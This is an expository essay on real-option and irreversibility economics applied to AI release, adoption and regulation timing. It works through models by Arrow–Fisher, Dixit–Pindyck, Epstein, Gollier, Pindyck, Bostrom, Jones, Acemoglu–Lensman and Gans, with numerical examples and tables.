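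The principle applies only if waiting does not reduce the good outcome itself. Suppose that by delaying, the company would lose a tenth of the good outcome as well as the immediate gain. With a good case of +60, holding back is then worth 0.6 × 54 = 32.4, which is still better than the 26 from releasing now. With a good case of +600, holding back is worth 324 and releasing now is worth 350, so the company should release. People who want to move quickly with AI often point to how large the benefits could be, but this is an argument against waiting only if part of the benefit is lost in the meantime, as it would be if patients died before a new treatment reached them.

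It also matters who bears the loss, because the −50 includes harm to people outside the company. If the company would bear only 10 of that 50, its expected loss from a mistake is 0.4 × 10 = 4. That is less than the immediate gain of 10, so the company will release even though waiting is better for everyone taken together. Most investment theory describes what is best for the investor. McDonald and Siegel's canal example shows that a government can use the same methods, but it has to count all the costs and benefits.

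### Two option values for one decision

The QOV in the release example is 20. The Dixit–Pindyck option value is the value of the best plan when the company can wait and learn, minus the value of the best plan when it has to decide now or never. In Traeger's notation, this is

max{Vˡ(0), V(1)} − max{V(1), Vⁿ(0)}.

With an immediate gain of 10, it is 36 − 26 = 10.

Both numbers are right, and Bernanke's rule relates them. By waiting, the company avoids an expected loss of 20 but gives up the immediate gain of 10. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the difference, 10. If the immediate gain is 25, QOV is still 20, but the company would give up more by waiting than it would avoid, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero.

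Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the Dixit–Pindyck option value and quasi-option value (QOV) were equivalent, which would have let environmental economists borrow results freely from investment theory. His proof works only if someone who expected to learn nothing would also wait. In the release example, that person would release at once, because releasing now is worth 26 and releasing later without information is worth only 16. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, corrected him by dividing the Dixit–Pindyck value into QOV and a "pure postponement value", which is what delay is worth without any learning. Here the postponement value is 16 − 26 = −10 and QOV is 20, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is 10.

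Their formula needs adjusting in other cases. With an immediate gain of 25, it gives 20 − 25 = −5, but the Dixit–Pindyck value, like QOV, can't be negative. The two values can also be equal. If there is no immediate gain and the bad case is −100, a company that expected to learn nothing would never release, and both values are 36. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, work out when this happens. They find that the Dixit–Pindyck value is smaller when a decision-maker who ignored learning would go ahead immediately, as in the release example.

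The two values need different decision rules. If the Dixit–Pindyck value is positive, the company should wait, and if it is zero, the ordinary NPV rule applies. If QOV is positive, the company still has to compare NPV with QOV plus SOV. Someone who treats QOV as the Dixit–Pindyck value will therefore wait too often. At an immediate gain of 25, this person would see a QOV of 20, wait, and lose 5 on average.

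The opposite confusion leads to releasing too early. An analyst who has learned that NPV must exceed "the option value" might compare the NPV of 26 with the Dixit–Pindyck value of 10 and recommend release. This counts the NPV twice, because the 10 is what remains after subtracting the NPV from the value of waiting. By releasing, the company loses an average of 10 compared with waiting.

Learning can still have value when the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero, as the case with an immediate gain of 25 shows. Traeger recommends the Dixit–Pindyck value as the simpler decision rule, and QOV together with SOV to show what is at stake. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) finds QOV of limited use in applied work. That seems right for a board that only has to choose between releasing and waiting, but a regulator who wants to know how large an immediate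 benefit would justify an irreversible release needs the figure of 20.

### Options to expand, abandon, stage and switch

Waiting is only one kind of real option. Trigeorgis describes several others in *Real Options*, using the example of an oil company that leases land, builds a plant and then adjusts its output as prices change. The main kinds also occur in AI.

| Option | What it allows | AI example |
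|---|---|---|
| Expand | Increase the scale if things go well | A hospital tries an AI scan reader in one department and later buys it for the rest |
| Abandon | Stop for good and recover what the assets will fetch | A company closes a loss-making data centre and sells the chips |
| Stage | Pay in instalments and decide at each one whether to continue | A developer pays for a small training run before deciding on the full one |
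| Switch | Change the inputs or the use | A cloud company stops training its own models on some chips and rents them out |

Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996) find in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* that the option to expand later generally reduces the incentive to invest today, while the option to disinvest raises it. A company that can easily add capacity next year loses little by starting small, and one that can sell its equipment at a good price risks little by starting now. Likewise, in the release example, a company that could cheaply withdraw its system had less reason to hold it back.

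An option to abandon is worth little if nobody else wants the assets. A data centre can outlast the chips and the demand its owners planned for, and *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) compares this risk to that of the excess fibre-optic cable telephone companies laid in the early 2000s. The cable eventually proved useful, but often too late for the people who financed it.

Some options exist only if a company acts. Trigeorgis calls these growth options, and his examples include a first-generation product that loses money but gives the company the experience to build a profitable second one. The same reasoning can justify a trial. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models AI adoption by a company that can deploy a system now, run a pilot or wait. Waiting preserves the company's flexibility but builds no ability to use the technology, whereas a pilot builds some of that ability and leaves the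 larger decision open.

Trigeorgis warns that several options in one project may not be worth the sum of their separate values, because using one can change what another is worth. For example, a hospital that has abandoned its scan reader can't also expand it. Splitting a decision into stages doesn't automatically create a real option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites Adner and Levinthal (2004) on the conditions for one, which include a limited possible loss and a genuine decision at the later date. A developer that publishes the weights of a small model and plans to publish those of a large one six months later can still cancel the second release, but the first is as irreversible as it would have been without the plan.

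## Does irreversibility always favour doing less now?

The irreversibility effect is the claim that when a commitment can't be undone, the prospect of learning more makes it best to commit less now. Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, established this in 1974 for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount committed. Many AI decisions fit neither description. For example, a hospital can buy any number of licences for an AI tool that reads scans, and the hundredth may be worth much less than the first. Restricting AI can also be irreversible, because a law may be hard to reverse and some of the losses from delay are permanent.

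### When the amount can vary

With an all-or-nothing choice, learning more later can raise only the value of holding back. A company that commits partly still has something to decide later, so learning can raise the value of a large commitment as well as a small one. The best amount to commit now falls only if learning raises the value of the small commitment more.

In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein found a condition for this. Let x₁ be the amount committed in the first period and x₂ the choice in the second. Between the two, the decision-maker receives some information and arrives at a set of probabilities, π, for what might be true. In the notation of Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, J(x₁, π) is the best expected payoff still available in the second period, given x₁ and π. The decision-maker chooses x₁ to maximise

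B₁(x₁) + E[J(x₁, π)],

where B₁ is the first-period benefit. Let J₁ be the slope of J, meaning the change in the later payoff when x₁ is slightly larger. Epstein's theorem has two parts:

- If J₁ is concave in π, better information never raises the best x₁.
- If J₁ is convex in π, better information never lowers it.

Better information makes π vary more across possible messages, while its average stays at the original probabilities. A useless test leaves π unchanged, and a perfect one moves every probability to 0 or 1. Spreading out a concave function's inputs around the same average lowers the function's average value. So if J₁ is concave, better information lowers the expected later payoff from committing more, and the decision-maker commits less.

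The release example meets the condition. Suppose the company can release its system to any fraction of users and extend the release next period, but can't withdraw it. If the later effects look good next period, the company will release to everyone, so releasing early doesn't change the later payoff and J₁ is 0. If they look bad, J₁ is the expected loss. Without information, the average later effect is +16, so J₁ is 0. With perfect information, J₁ averages 0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × 50 = −20. The immediate gain of 10 is therefore enough to justify release without information, but not with perfect information.

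Epstein also found cases that go the other way. In one, a company must choose its capital now but can choose its labour later, when it knows more about the price of its product. Suppose a cloud company builds a data centre that it can neither resell nor enlarge, and later decides how many staff to hire. Its output is K^¼ × L^½, where K is the size of the centre and L is the number of staff. The price of computing will be either 50 or 150, with equal probability. The company's best profit before the cost of the centre is then proportional to √K times the square of the price it plans for. If it learns nothing before hiring, it has to plan for the average price of 100, whose square is 10,000. If it learns the price first, the average of the squares is (2,500 + 22,500) ÷ 2 = 12,500, which is 25% higher. The best size for the centre is proportional to the square of this figure, so a company that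 expects to learn the price should build about 56% more capacity, even though the investment is irreversible and its value is uncertain.

Narain and colleagues argue that such cases don't violate the irreversibility effect if it is defined properly. Because the company can't add capacity later, building a small centre preserves no options. A large centre lets it produce a lot if the price is high and little if it is low. They therefore define the effect as a move towards the most flexible choice, which is sometimes the larger one. A small centre would be more flexible if staff could easily do the work of chips. The effect also takes its usual form if the company can buy more chips next year. On this definition, a hospital that keeps paying radiologists while it tries out a scan reader may be preserving its options by spending more.

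They accept one ordinary economic problem as an exception. A person divides wealth over three periods and will learn before the second what return savings will earn. Consumption is irreversible, so saving is the flexible choice. But someone who strongly prefers steady consumption may save less because they expect to learn the return. The information will make later periods better on average, so they spend part of the gain early to even out their consumption. In simulations that separate this preference from risk aversion, Narain and colleagues find that the preference causes the exception. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reaches a similar conclusion, and finds that the effect holds whenever information is worth more to someone with more flexibility.

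Narain and colleagues call the exception "somewhat special", because analysts of investment usually just add up discounted benefits over time. That seems right for a hospital buying software, but it is less convincing for AI decisions that could change a whole country's income, since people's preferences about when to consume would then affect the answer.

### When better science is a reason for caution

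The precautionary principle is the best-known rule about uncertain and irreversible harm. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against such harm for lack of full scientific certainty. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked a more precise question. If scientists are going to learn more about a danger, should society take more precautions now than if it expected to learn nothing?

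In their model, society uses an amount c₁ of something now and c₂ later. Each unit may do harm x, which appears only in the second period, and a fraction δ of the first period's use still contributes to it. The total payoff is

u(c₁) + v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)),

where u and v measure how much people value consumption in each period. Researchers learn more about x before society chooses c₂. The model could describe a pollutant, or an AI service that erodes its users' skills a little more each time they rely on it.

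The prospect of research has two opposing effects. It will help society choose better later, so people can expect to be better off and have less reason to make sacrifices now. But society will also respond to what it learns, perhaps by using a great deal if the harm looks small, and this makes its future exposure more variable. People who worry about a riskier future will hold back now to prepare for it. The balance depends on two properties of v, written here with primes for its successive derivatives:

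- Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how strongly people dislike risk.
- Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly they save when the future becomes riskier.

Gollier and colleagues find that better information lowers the best level of use now only if P is greater than 2A. This condition guarantees the result if there are only two possible levels of harm, if the risk is small, or if v belongs to a standard family of functions. For any v outside that family, better information lowers the best level of use now for some risks and raises it for others.

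The condition is easiest to interpret when relative risk aversion is constant. An extra unit of consumption is then worth c^(−γ), where γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of the next unit, and if γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. The derivatives are

v′ = c^(−γ), v″ = −γc^(−γ−1), v‴ = γ(γ + 1)c^(−γ−2),

so A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c. Prudence is more than twice risk aversion when γ + 1 > 2γ, which means that γ has to be below 1.

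That is a demanding requirement, because Gollier and colleagues report statistical estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and macroeconomists usually work with values of 1 or more. As long as society can still adjust freely later, the coming research does not change the best level of use now if γ is exactly 1, and is a reason to use more now if γ is higher.

Irreversibility changes this. Gollier and colleagues add the constraint that c₂ can't be negative, so society can stop using the substance but can't take back what it has already used. They then simulate research that shifts the odds between high and low harm from 50:50 to as much as 70:30.

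| γ | Effect of better research on use now, without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls from 10 to 4 | Falls from 10 to less than 2 |
| 1 | None | None at first, then a fall |
| 2 | Rises | Falls over some ranges and rises over others |

The constraint has no effect if the research can move the odds only to about 55:45, because no finding would then make society want to take back past use. So an irreversible harm and ongoing research are a reason to do less now only if the research could produce a finding that would make people wish they could undo what they had done.

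Narain and colleagues object that Gollier and colleagues' condition is sufficient for the irreversibility effect but not necessary. Both groups can be right, because the condition is necessary only for a guarantee that covers every possible improvement in information. A particular decision-maker faces only one such improvement, and caution may be best for that one even if the condition fails. Even where precaution is efficient, it may not happen. Gollier and Treich (2003) conclude in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy.

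### When the precaution is irreversible too

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two irreversibilities with opposite effects on timing. Money spent on a precaution, such as a power station's filter, cannot be recovered, which is a reason to wait and learn more first. The damage from pollution cannot be undone either, which is a reason to act sooner. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis overstates the case for the policy if it ignores the first reason and understates it if it ignores the second.

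In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) gives an example in which factories emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and each ton does $20 of damage for every year it remains. The pollutant decays by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%, so the present value of the damage from each ton is $20 ÷ (0.02 + 0.04) = $333. Each year's emissions therefore do $100 million of damage in present value, and ending them permanently is worth $100 million ÷ 0.04 = $2.5 billion. A policy that does this has a sunk cost of $2 billion, so its net present value is $0.5 billion.

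In ten years, however, society will learn whether the yearly damage from a ton is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. If it waits, it will adopt the policy only if the damage is $30. Acting now means paying $2 billion for certain instead of facing a 50% chance of paying it in ten years, which adds $1.330 billion to the expected cost. It also avoids $1.243 billion in pollution damage. Waiting is therefore better by $0.087 billion, despite the policy's positive NPV, but small changes to the example would make acting now better.

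| Case | Extra cost of acting now ($ billion) | Extra benefit of acting now ($ billion) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait, by 0.087 |
| Pollutant decays by only 1% a year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act, by 0.162 |
| Society can recover 90% of the policy's cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act, by 0.098 |
| Damage will be $0 or $40 a ton | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait, by 0.506 |

The case for acting now is stronger when the damage is more lasting and when society can reverse the policy at low cost. In the original example, acting now is better if society can recover more than about 75% of the cost.

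In the last row the worst outcome is worse, yet the example favours waiting more strongly. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". It is Bernanke's bad news principle applied to a regulator, whose irreversible mistake would be to spend $2 billion on a danger that turns out to be small. If the danger turns out to be large, society will adopt the policy anyway. So as long as the average damage stays at $20, only the favourable outcome affects when to act. This reasoning assumes that society can still act in ten years. If the bad outcome were an AI system that people could no longer control, a government that had waited would be too late to adopt any policy.

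The case for waiting can be stronger when society can act at any time, rather than only now or in exactly ten years. In Pindyck's 1998 model, if damage fluctuates by 20% a year, it is best to adopt the policy only when yearly damage reaches $32 a ton, twice the level at which the policy's NPV turns positive. At a volatility of 40%, the threshold is about $60, or 3.7 times that level. The multiples are the same for McDonald and Siegel's investment because a policy with a sunk cost and no deadline has the same mathematical form.

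Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, argue that earlier work reached this conclusion because only the irreversibility of the policy affected its results. In their own model, polluters can't remove past emissions, but society can pay once to bring the stock of pollution down to its desired level. If that costs less than about $10 a ton, it is reasonable to take more risk now, and the best level of pollution is higher than it would be if both irreversibilities were ignored; if it costs more, the best level is lower. At their main estimate of $27.28 a ton, taken from a well-known climate model, society should pollute less.

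The figure of $10 depends on assumptions that could not be firmly established, including a volatility set as high as the model allowed. The general pattern, that cheaper clean-up allows earlier release, is more useful than the number. An AI company that can correct a hosted model overnight can clean up cheaply, so it can release the model earlier. A company that publishes weights would have to rely on much more expensive measures, such as helping every possible victim defend themselves.

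### Should legislatures wait?

Kaivanto (2025) notes in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that some interest groups in AI policy debates appeal to the precautionary principle and others to an "innovation principle". Option value can support either side, depending on whether one treats the technology or the law as the irreversible step.

In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Rinehart (2025) applies option value to the law. Rinehart argues that regulators have a real option, since they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know where problems arise. Rushing to close the gap between technology and law risks getting the rules wrong. AI would still be regulated in the meantime, because the US federal government already has more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other documents,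 as well as powers over consumer protection and product recalls.

Rinehart's argument implicitly assumes that a bad statute is hard to repeal and that the money companies spend complying with it is hard to recover. If these mistakes were easy to undo, a legislature could act now and correct them later. The assumption is plausible for some rules. A company that redesigns its model to meet a legal standard can't get the engineers' time back, although one that files a yearly report can stop once the rule is repealed.

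Waiting also has drawbacks for the companies it is supposed to protect. Rinehart observes that when a regulator keeps its options open, companies face regulatory uncertainty, which is why many want clear rules. By Bernanke's reasoning, a company that expects to learn next year what the law will require has a reason to postpone investing.

Rinehart responds to worries about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, by arguing that detection is more important than prevention. This works for dangers that develop slowly enough for a government to respond, but not for a catastrophe that is already unstoppable when a legislature detects it.

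Gibson and Tang's Harvard Kennedy School paper, *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), draws a different conclusion from the same theory. They treat regulation as an investment that contains options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. Because the harm could be close to existential, they think policymakers should err on the side of caution, but also monitor the results and be willing to reopen their decisions. In Pindyck's example, this amounts to raising the share of the policy's cost that society can recover. Regulators can do that by choosing rules whose costs arise year by year, but not by promising to review a rule that has already made every company rebuild its systems.

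Keeping the option to regulate later may require some investment now. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while building the information and legal authority they would need to regulate well. A government with no staff who understand AI can't make much use of a legal right to wait and then act.

The EU's AI Act is one test of how hard AI law is to change. It came into force in August 2024. Most of its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters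 Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). The EU had revised a central part of the law within two years, six days before the first deadline. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images, so lawmakers could tighten the Act as well as loosen it.

This is evidence against treating an AI statute as irreversible. It is weaker evidence about compliance costs, because a company that had prepared early for August 2026 could not recover what it had spent. Pindyck points out that companies that expect a possible reversal will delay some of their spending, so less of the cost is sunk. The Omnibus gives companies more reason to delay. This makes the policy cheaper to reverse but also less effective, because companies have less reason to prepare for a deadline they expect to move. The EU also changed these duties before they applied, and it could be harder to remove duties that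 regulators and companies have already organised themselves around.

All these arguments assume that legislatures will learn while they wait. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) finds that learning mainly from AI in use generally favours faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman find that delay can still be best when the harm is partly irreversible.

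### Losses that delay makes permanent

If AI leads to a cure for a disease, the loss to people who die of the disease before the cure arrives is irreversible. The release example already covers such losses, because the deaths count as part of the immediate gain of 10 that the company permanently gives up by waiting. A decision-maker can stop waiting at any time but can't undo the launch of a dangerous system. Still, if each year of delay causes a large enough loss, that loss outweighs the value of keeping the choice open.

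The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that it is very large for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the starting point is that about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. Suppose launching it now would kill everyone with probability x. Launching raises life expectancy if

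(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The 97% figure, like an ordinary NPV, compares launching now with never launching, so it can't show that launching now is better than launching next year. For that we need to know how much safer a delay would make the launch. Suppose the risk is 20% today and 1 person in 40 dies each year. Launching now gives people an 80% chance of reaching the new era. After a year's delay, 97.5% of them are still alive, so the delay is worthwhile only if that year's safety work lowers the risk by slightly more than 2 percentage points, to below about 18% (1 − 0.80 ÷ 0.975).

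Even this may overstate the harm of a short delay. Bostrom's basic model uses a constant yearly death rate of 1 in 40, which gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the early years. The actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 1% of the world's population. At a rate of 0.8%, the year of safety work would need to reduce the risk by only about 0.6 percentage points to justify the delay.

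Bostrom's fuller models account for timing, and in them some delay is often best. The best delay is usually a single-digit number of years unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. An early launch is better if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, or very slow, because waiting gains little. In many of the models, it is best to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, since researchers can learn most about its safety by studying the actual system. In one version, they run repeated safety tests and launch sooner if the system passes. Bostrom notes that these tests are valuable only if the people in charge let the results affect their decision, which is also a condition for any positive QOV.

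These results depend on several assumptions besides the medical one. Bostrom considers only people who are already alive, and averages over them, although the old and the sick gain more from an early launch than the young and healthy. In the simplest calculation, he also treats a 1,400-year life as 35 times as good as a 40-year one. He doubts that most people see it this way, since few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. In some later models, he therefore gives less weight to additional years, which lengthens the best delay.

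Counting future people changes the answer far more. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) considered the loss from delaying technology when every possible future life counts. The loss is enormous, but Bostrom now summarises the result as showing that even very long delays can be best in theory if they reduce existential risk. Suppose humanity could have a billion good years ahead of it. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of them, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. A delay of ten years would be justified if it reduced the risk by one part in a hundred million. This argument assumes that future lives count as much as present ones and that the good future will still be available after the delay.

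In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones weighs faster economic growth against the risk of extinction. In his main model, AI raises yearly growth from 2% to 10% but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He values a year of life at six times average yearly consumption and calculates the largest risk worth taking for different values of γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion.

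| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is above 1, consumption can raise the value of a year of life only up to a limit. At a γ of 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only about 7%. This limit does not apply to longer lives, so halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on whether AI will extend lives than on how rich it will make people.

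Jones's result is compatible with that of Gollier and colleagues, who found that with a γ of 2, coming research could justify using more of a dangerous substance now. Jones calculates how much risk to accept, while Gollier and colleagues calculate how that amount should change when people expect to learn more. A society with a γ of 2 may therefore accept very little risk and still have no reason to accept even less when it expects more research.

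Jones also finds that concern for the distant future can make people more willing to gamble. With infinite consumption and a γ of 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but raises it from about 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion because it treats delay differently. Jones compares using AI with never using it, so refusing it deprives every later generation of longer lives, while Bostrom treats a delay as only postponing the benefits. If people could still have the longer lives after waiting twenty years for a safer system, they would lose twenty years of those benefits by waiting, and the 91% figure would be little help in deciding whether to go ahead now.

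Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay using AI until the risk is lower, but leaves that possibility out of the calculation. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include safety progress during a pause. An error in the original code produced some wrong answers about the best length of pause. In the corrected version, released in August 2025, pausing is best in some cases.

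## What if the only way to learn about AI is to use it?

Arrow and Fisher's argument for holding back assumes that people will learn what the wilderness is worth whether or not anyone builds on it. Economists call this independent learning, and it comes through time or research. Dependent learning happens only if somebody takes at least part of the step being considered. If most learning about AI is dependent, a society that holds back gives up the information as well as the benefits, which may be a reason to move sooner.

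Freeman's *The quasi-option value of irreversible development* (1984) and Miller and Lad's *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions* (1984) independently raised this objection to quasi-option value (QOV), pointing out that development may itself produce the information. In their 1985 reply, Fisher and Hanemann accepted the logic, writing that the case for some development is obviously stronger if people can learn its consequences only by developing. They argued that the objection's practical importance depends on two empirical questions: whether development really is the only source of the information, and how much development it takes to get it.

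An oil company off the California coast probably has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. But those wells resolve uncertainty about the benefits of development. In most cases where economists had used QOV, the main uncertainty was about the environmental costs, or the value of what development would destroy. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann therefore thought that independent learning was often the more relevant assumption, and in the published version of their reply (1987) they describe the finding that QOV is positive as "surprisingly robust" to different assumptions about learning.

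Graham-Tomasi agrees that Miller and Lad's point undermines the standard results, but adds that in many circumstances people will learn more if they conserve more, which strengthens the case for waiting. AI companies may also learn more by holding back, because a company can monitor how customers use a model it keeps on its own computers, but sees very little of what people do with weights they have downloaded.

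### Learning that comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) assumes that learning about AI doesn't depend on using it. In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or switch to AI, which improves faster. AI may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that use AI will be unable to switch back. Their example is secondary schools, which might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed students' learning.

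Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet, and let λ be the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming at all. Society updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

So each year without a disaster is mildly good news, and the odds of a disaster, μ/(1 − μ), shrink at the rate λ. If μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year, μ falls to about 8% after 20 such years, 3% after 40 and 1% after 60.

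A sector should adopt AI when the extra output this year is greater than the expected loss from being unable to switch back:

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Here Q_O and Q_N are the qualities of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. The sector's output with AI is αQ_N, the damage AI does each year after a disaster is δQ_N, and η is the probability that the sector can't switch back. On the right-hand side, μλ is the chance per year of a disaster. The brackets contain the present value of what the sector loses if it is stuck with AI, which is the output it would have had from the old technology plus the amount by which AI's damage exceeds AI's output.

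If η is zero, the right-hand side is zero too, and a sector should adopt AI as soon as AI produces more than the old technology. The result was the same in the release example when the company could withdraw its system at no cost.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a 20% initial probability of disaster. If one is coming, it takes an expected 20 years to arrive. Half of the sectors using AI can't switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4%, the old technology grows by 2% a year, and AI starts out no better than the old technology. The best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if AI grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. These figures come from solving the adoption condition for individual sectors.

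| Yearly damage after a disaster, relative to output from AI | AI grows by 2.6% | AI grows by 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | Adopt in year 18 | Adopt in year 9 |
| 3 times | Adopt in year 35 | Adopt in year 48 |
| 5 times | Adopt in year 43 | Adopt in year 59 |

The least dangerous sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology sooner, because it overtakes the old one sooner. The more dangerous sectors should adopt it later, for two reasons. First, damage is proportional to AI's capabilities, so it grows faster too. In present value, a sector that is stuck would suffer 71 times the current yearly excess damage if AI grows by 2.6% a year (1 ÷ 0.014), but 500 times if it grows by 3.8% (1 ÷ 0.002). Second, when growth is close to the discount rate, most of AI's value lies in the distant future, so a delay of a few decades forfeits relatively little of it.

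This surprising result is sensitive to the discount rate. At 5% instead of 4%, the same condition gives full adoption after about 36 years for the slower-growing technology and 32 years for the faster-growing one, so faster growth no longer slows adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth always favours adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output.

The 40 and 60 years aren't a forecast either. The growth rates come from a 2023 projection, and the 20% is double the median estimate of existential risk in a 2022 survey of AI experts. The model also starts with no sector using AI, which was already untrue when the paper appeared. The calibration better supports the more limited claim that a moderate risk can justify decades of delay in dangerous sectors if many of them couldn't switch back and society would learn about the danger anyway.

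Companies would adopt faster than this if left alone, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxes on the use of AI, or a rule that lets sectors with little potential for harm adopt freely while the others wait until a set date. Whether such a gradual rollout counts as incremental policy is a separate question.

They assume that a disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors use AI, so society could discover it even if no sector had adopted AI. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widely used. They acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning, but leave this question to future research.

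### Learning that comes with use

Gans assumes the opposite. In the first of two periods, society adopts AI to an extent x₁ between 0 and 1. AI brings a benefit b per unit of adoption, and with probability μ it also does damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the probability that society finds out in time for the second period is x₁. Society therefore learns nothing if it doesn't use AI, and learns the truth for certain if it adopts AI fully.

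Suppose b is 1, d is 3, and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so a benefit of 1 in the second period is worth 0.9 today. A society that expected to learn nothing would adopt AI only if μ was below 1/3, the value at which the expected damage equals the benefit.

If society can reverse adoption, it can adopt fully, find out, and stop if the news is bad. This plan is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

which is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb) = 1.9 ÷ 3.9, or about 0.49. (The January 2024 draft of the paper has d − δb in the denominator, which doesn't follow from the payoffs it gives.) At a μ of 0.4, for example, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period. But there is a 60% chance that it will find AI harmless and gain 1 in the second period, which is worth 0.54 today. So it should adopt AI even though it expects AI to do more harm than good in the first period.

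If adoption is irreversible, society can extend it in the second period but can't reduce it. As long as society would go on to full adoption in the absence of bad news, the plan is worth

x₁(b − μd) + δ[b − μd + μ(d − b)x₁(1 − x₁)].

The value of learning is in the product x₁(1 − x₁). Greater use makes harm more likely to show up, but it leaves less of the economy in which society can still act on the discovery. The product is largest when half of the economy adopts and is zero when all of it does, because the information then comes too late to use. The best first step is

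x₁ = ½ + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b)),

or full adoption if this is more than 1. At a μ of 0.30, it is 59%. At 0.34, a society that expected to learn nothing would stay out, but one that learns by use should adopt 48%. At 0.40, the formula gives 36%, but that plan has a negative value, so society shouldn't adopt at all. Partial adoption stops being worthwhile at a μ of about 0.37, compared with 0.42 in the draft.

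Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", in which tests find the harm with a fixed probability, however widely people use AI. An optimistic society expects AI's benefits to exceed its damage, and a pessimistic one doesn't. The two ways of learning affect first-period adoption as follows, compared with a society that learns nothing.

| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
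| Learning by use | Adopt sooner | Adopt less at first if optimistic, possibly more if pessimistic |
| Lab learning | No change | Adopt less at first if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

These are the best levels of adoption in the first period, using the same numbers as before and assuming tests find a real harm half the time.

| Probability that AI is harmful | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
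|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning by use, reversible | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Learning by use, irreversible | 100% | 59% | 48% | 0 | 0 |
| Lab learning, reversible | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lab learning, irreversible | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

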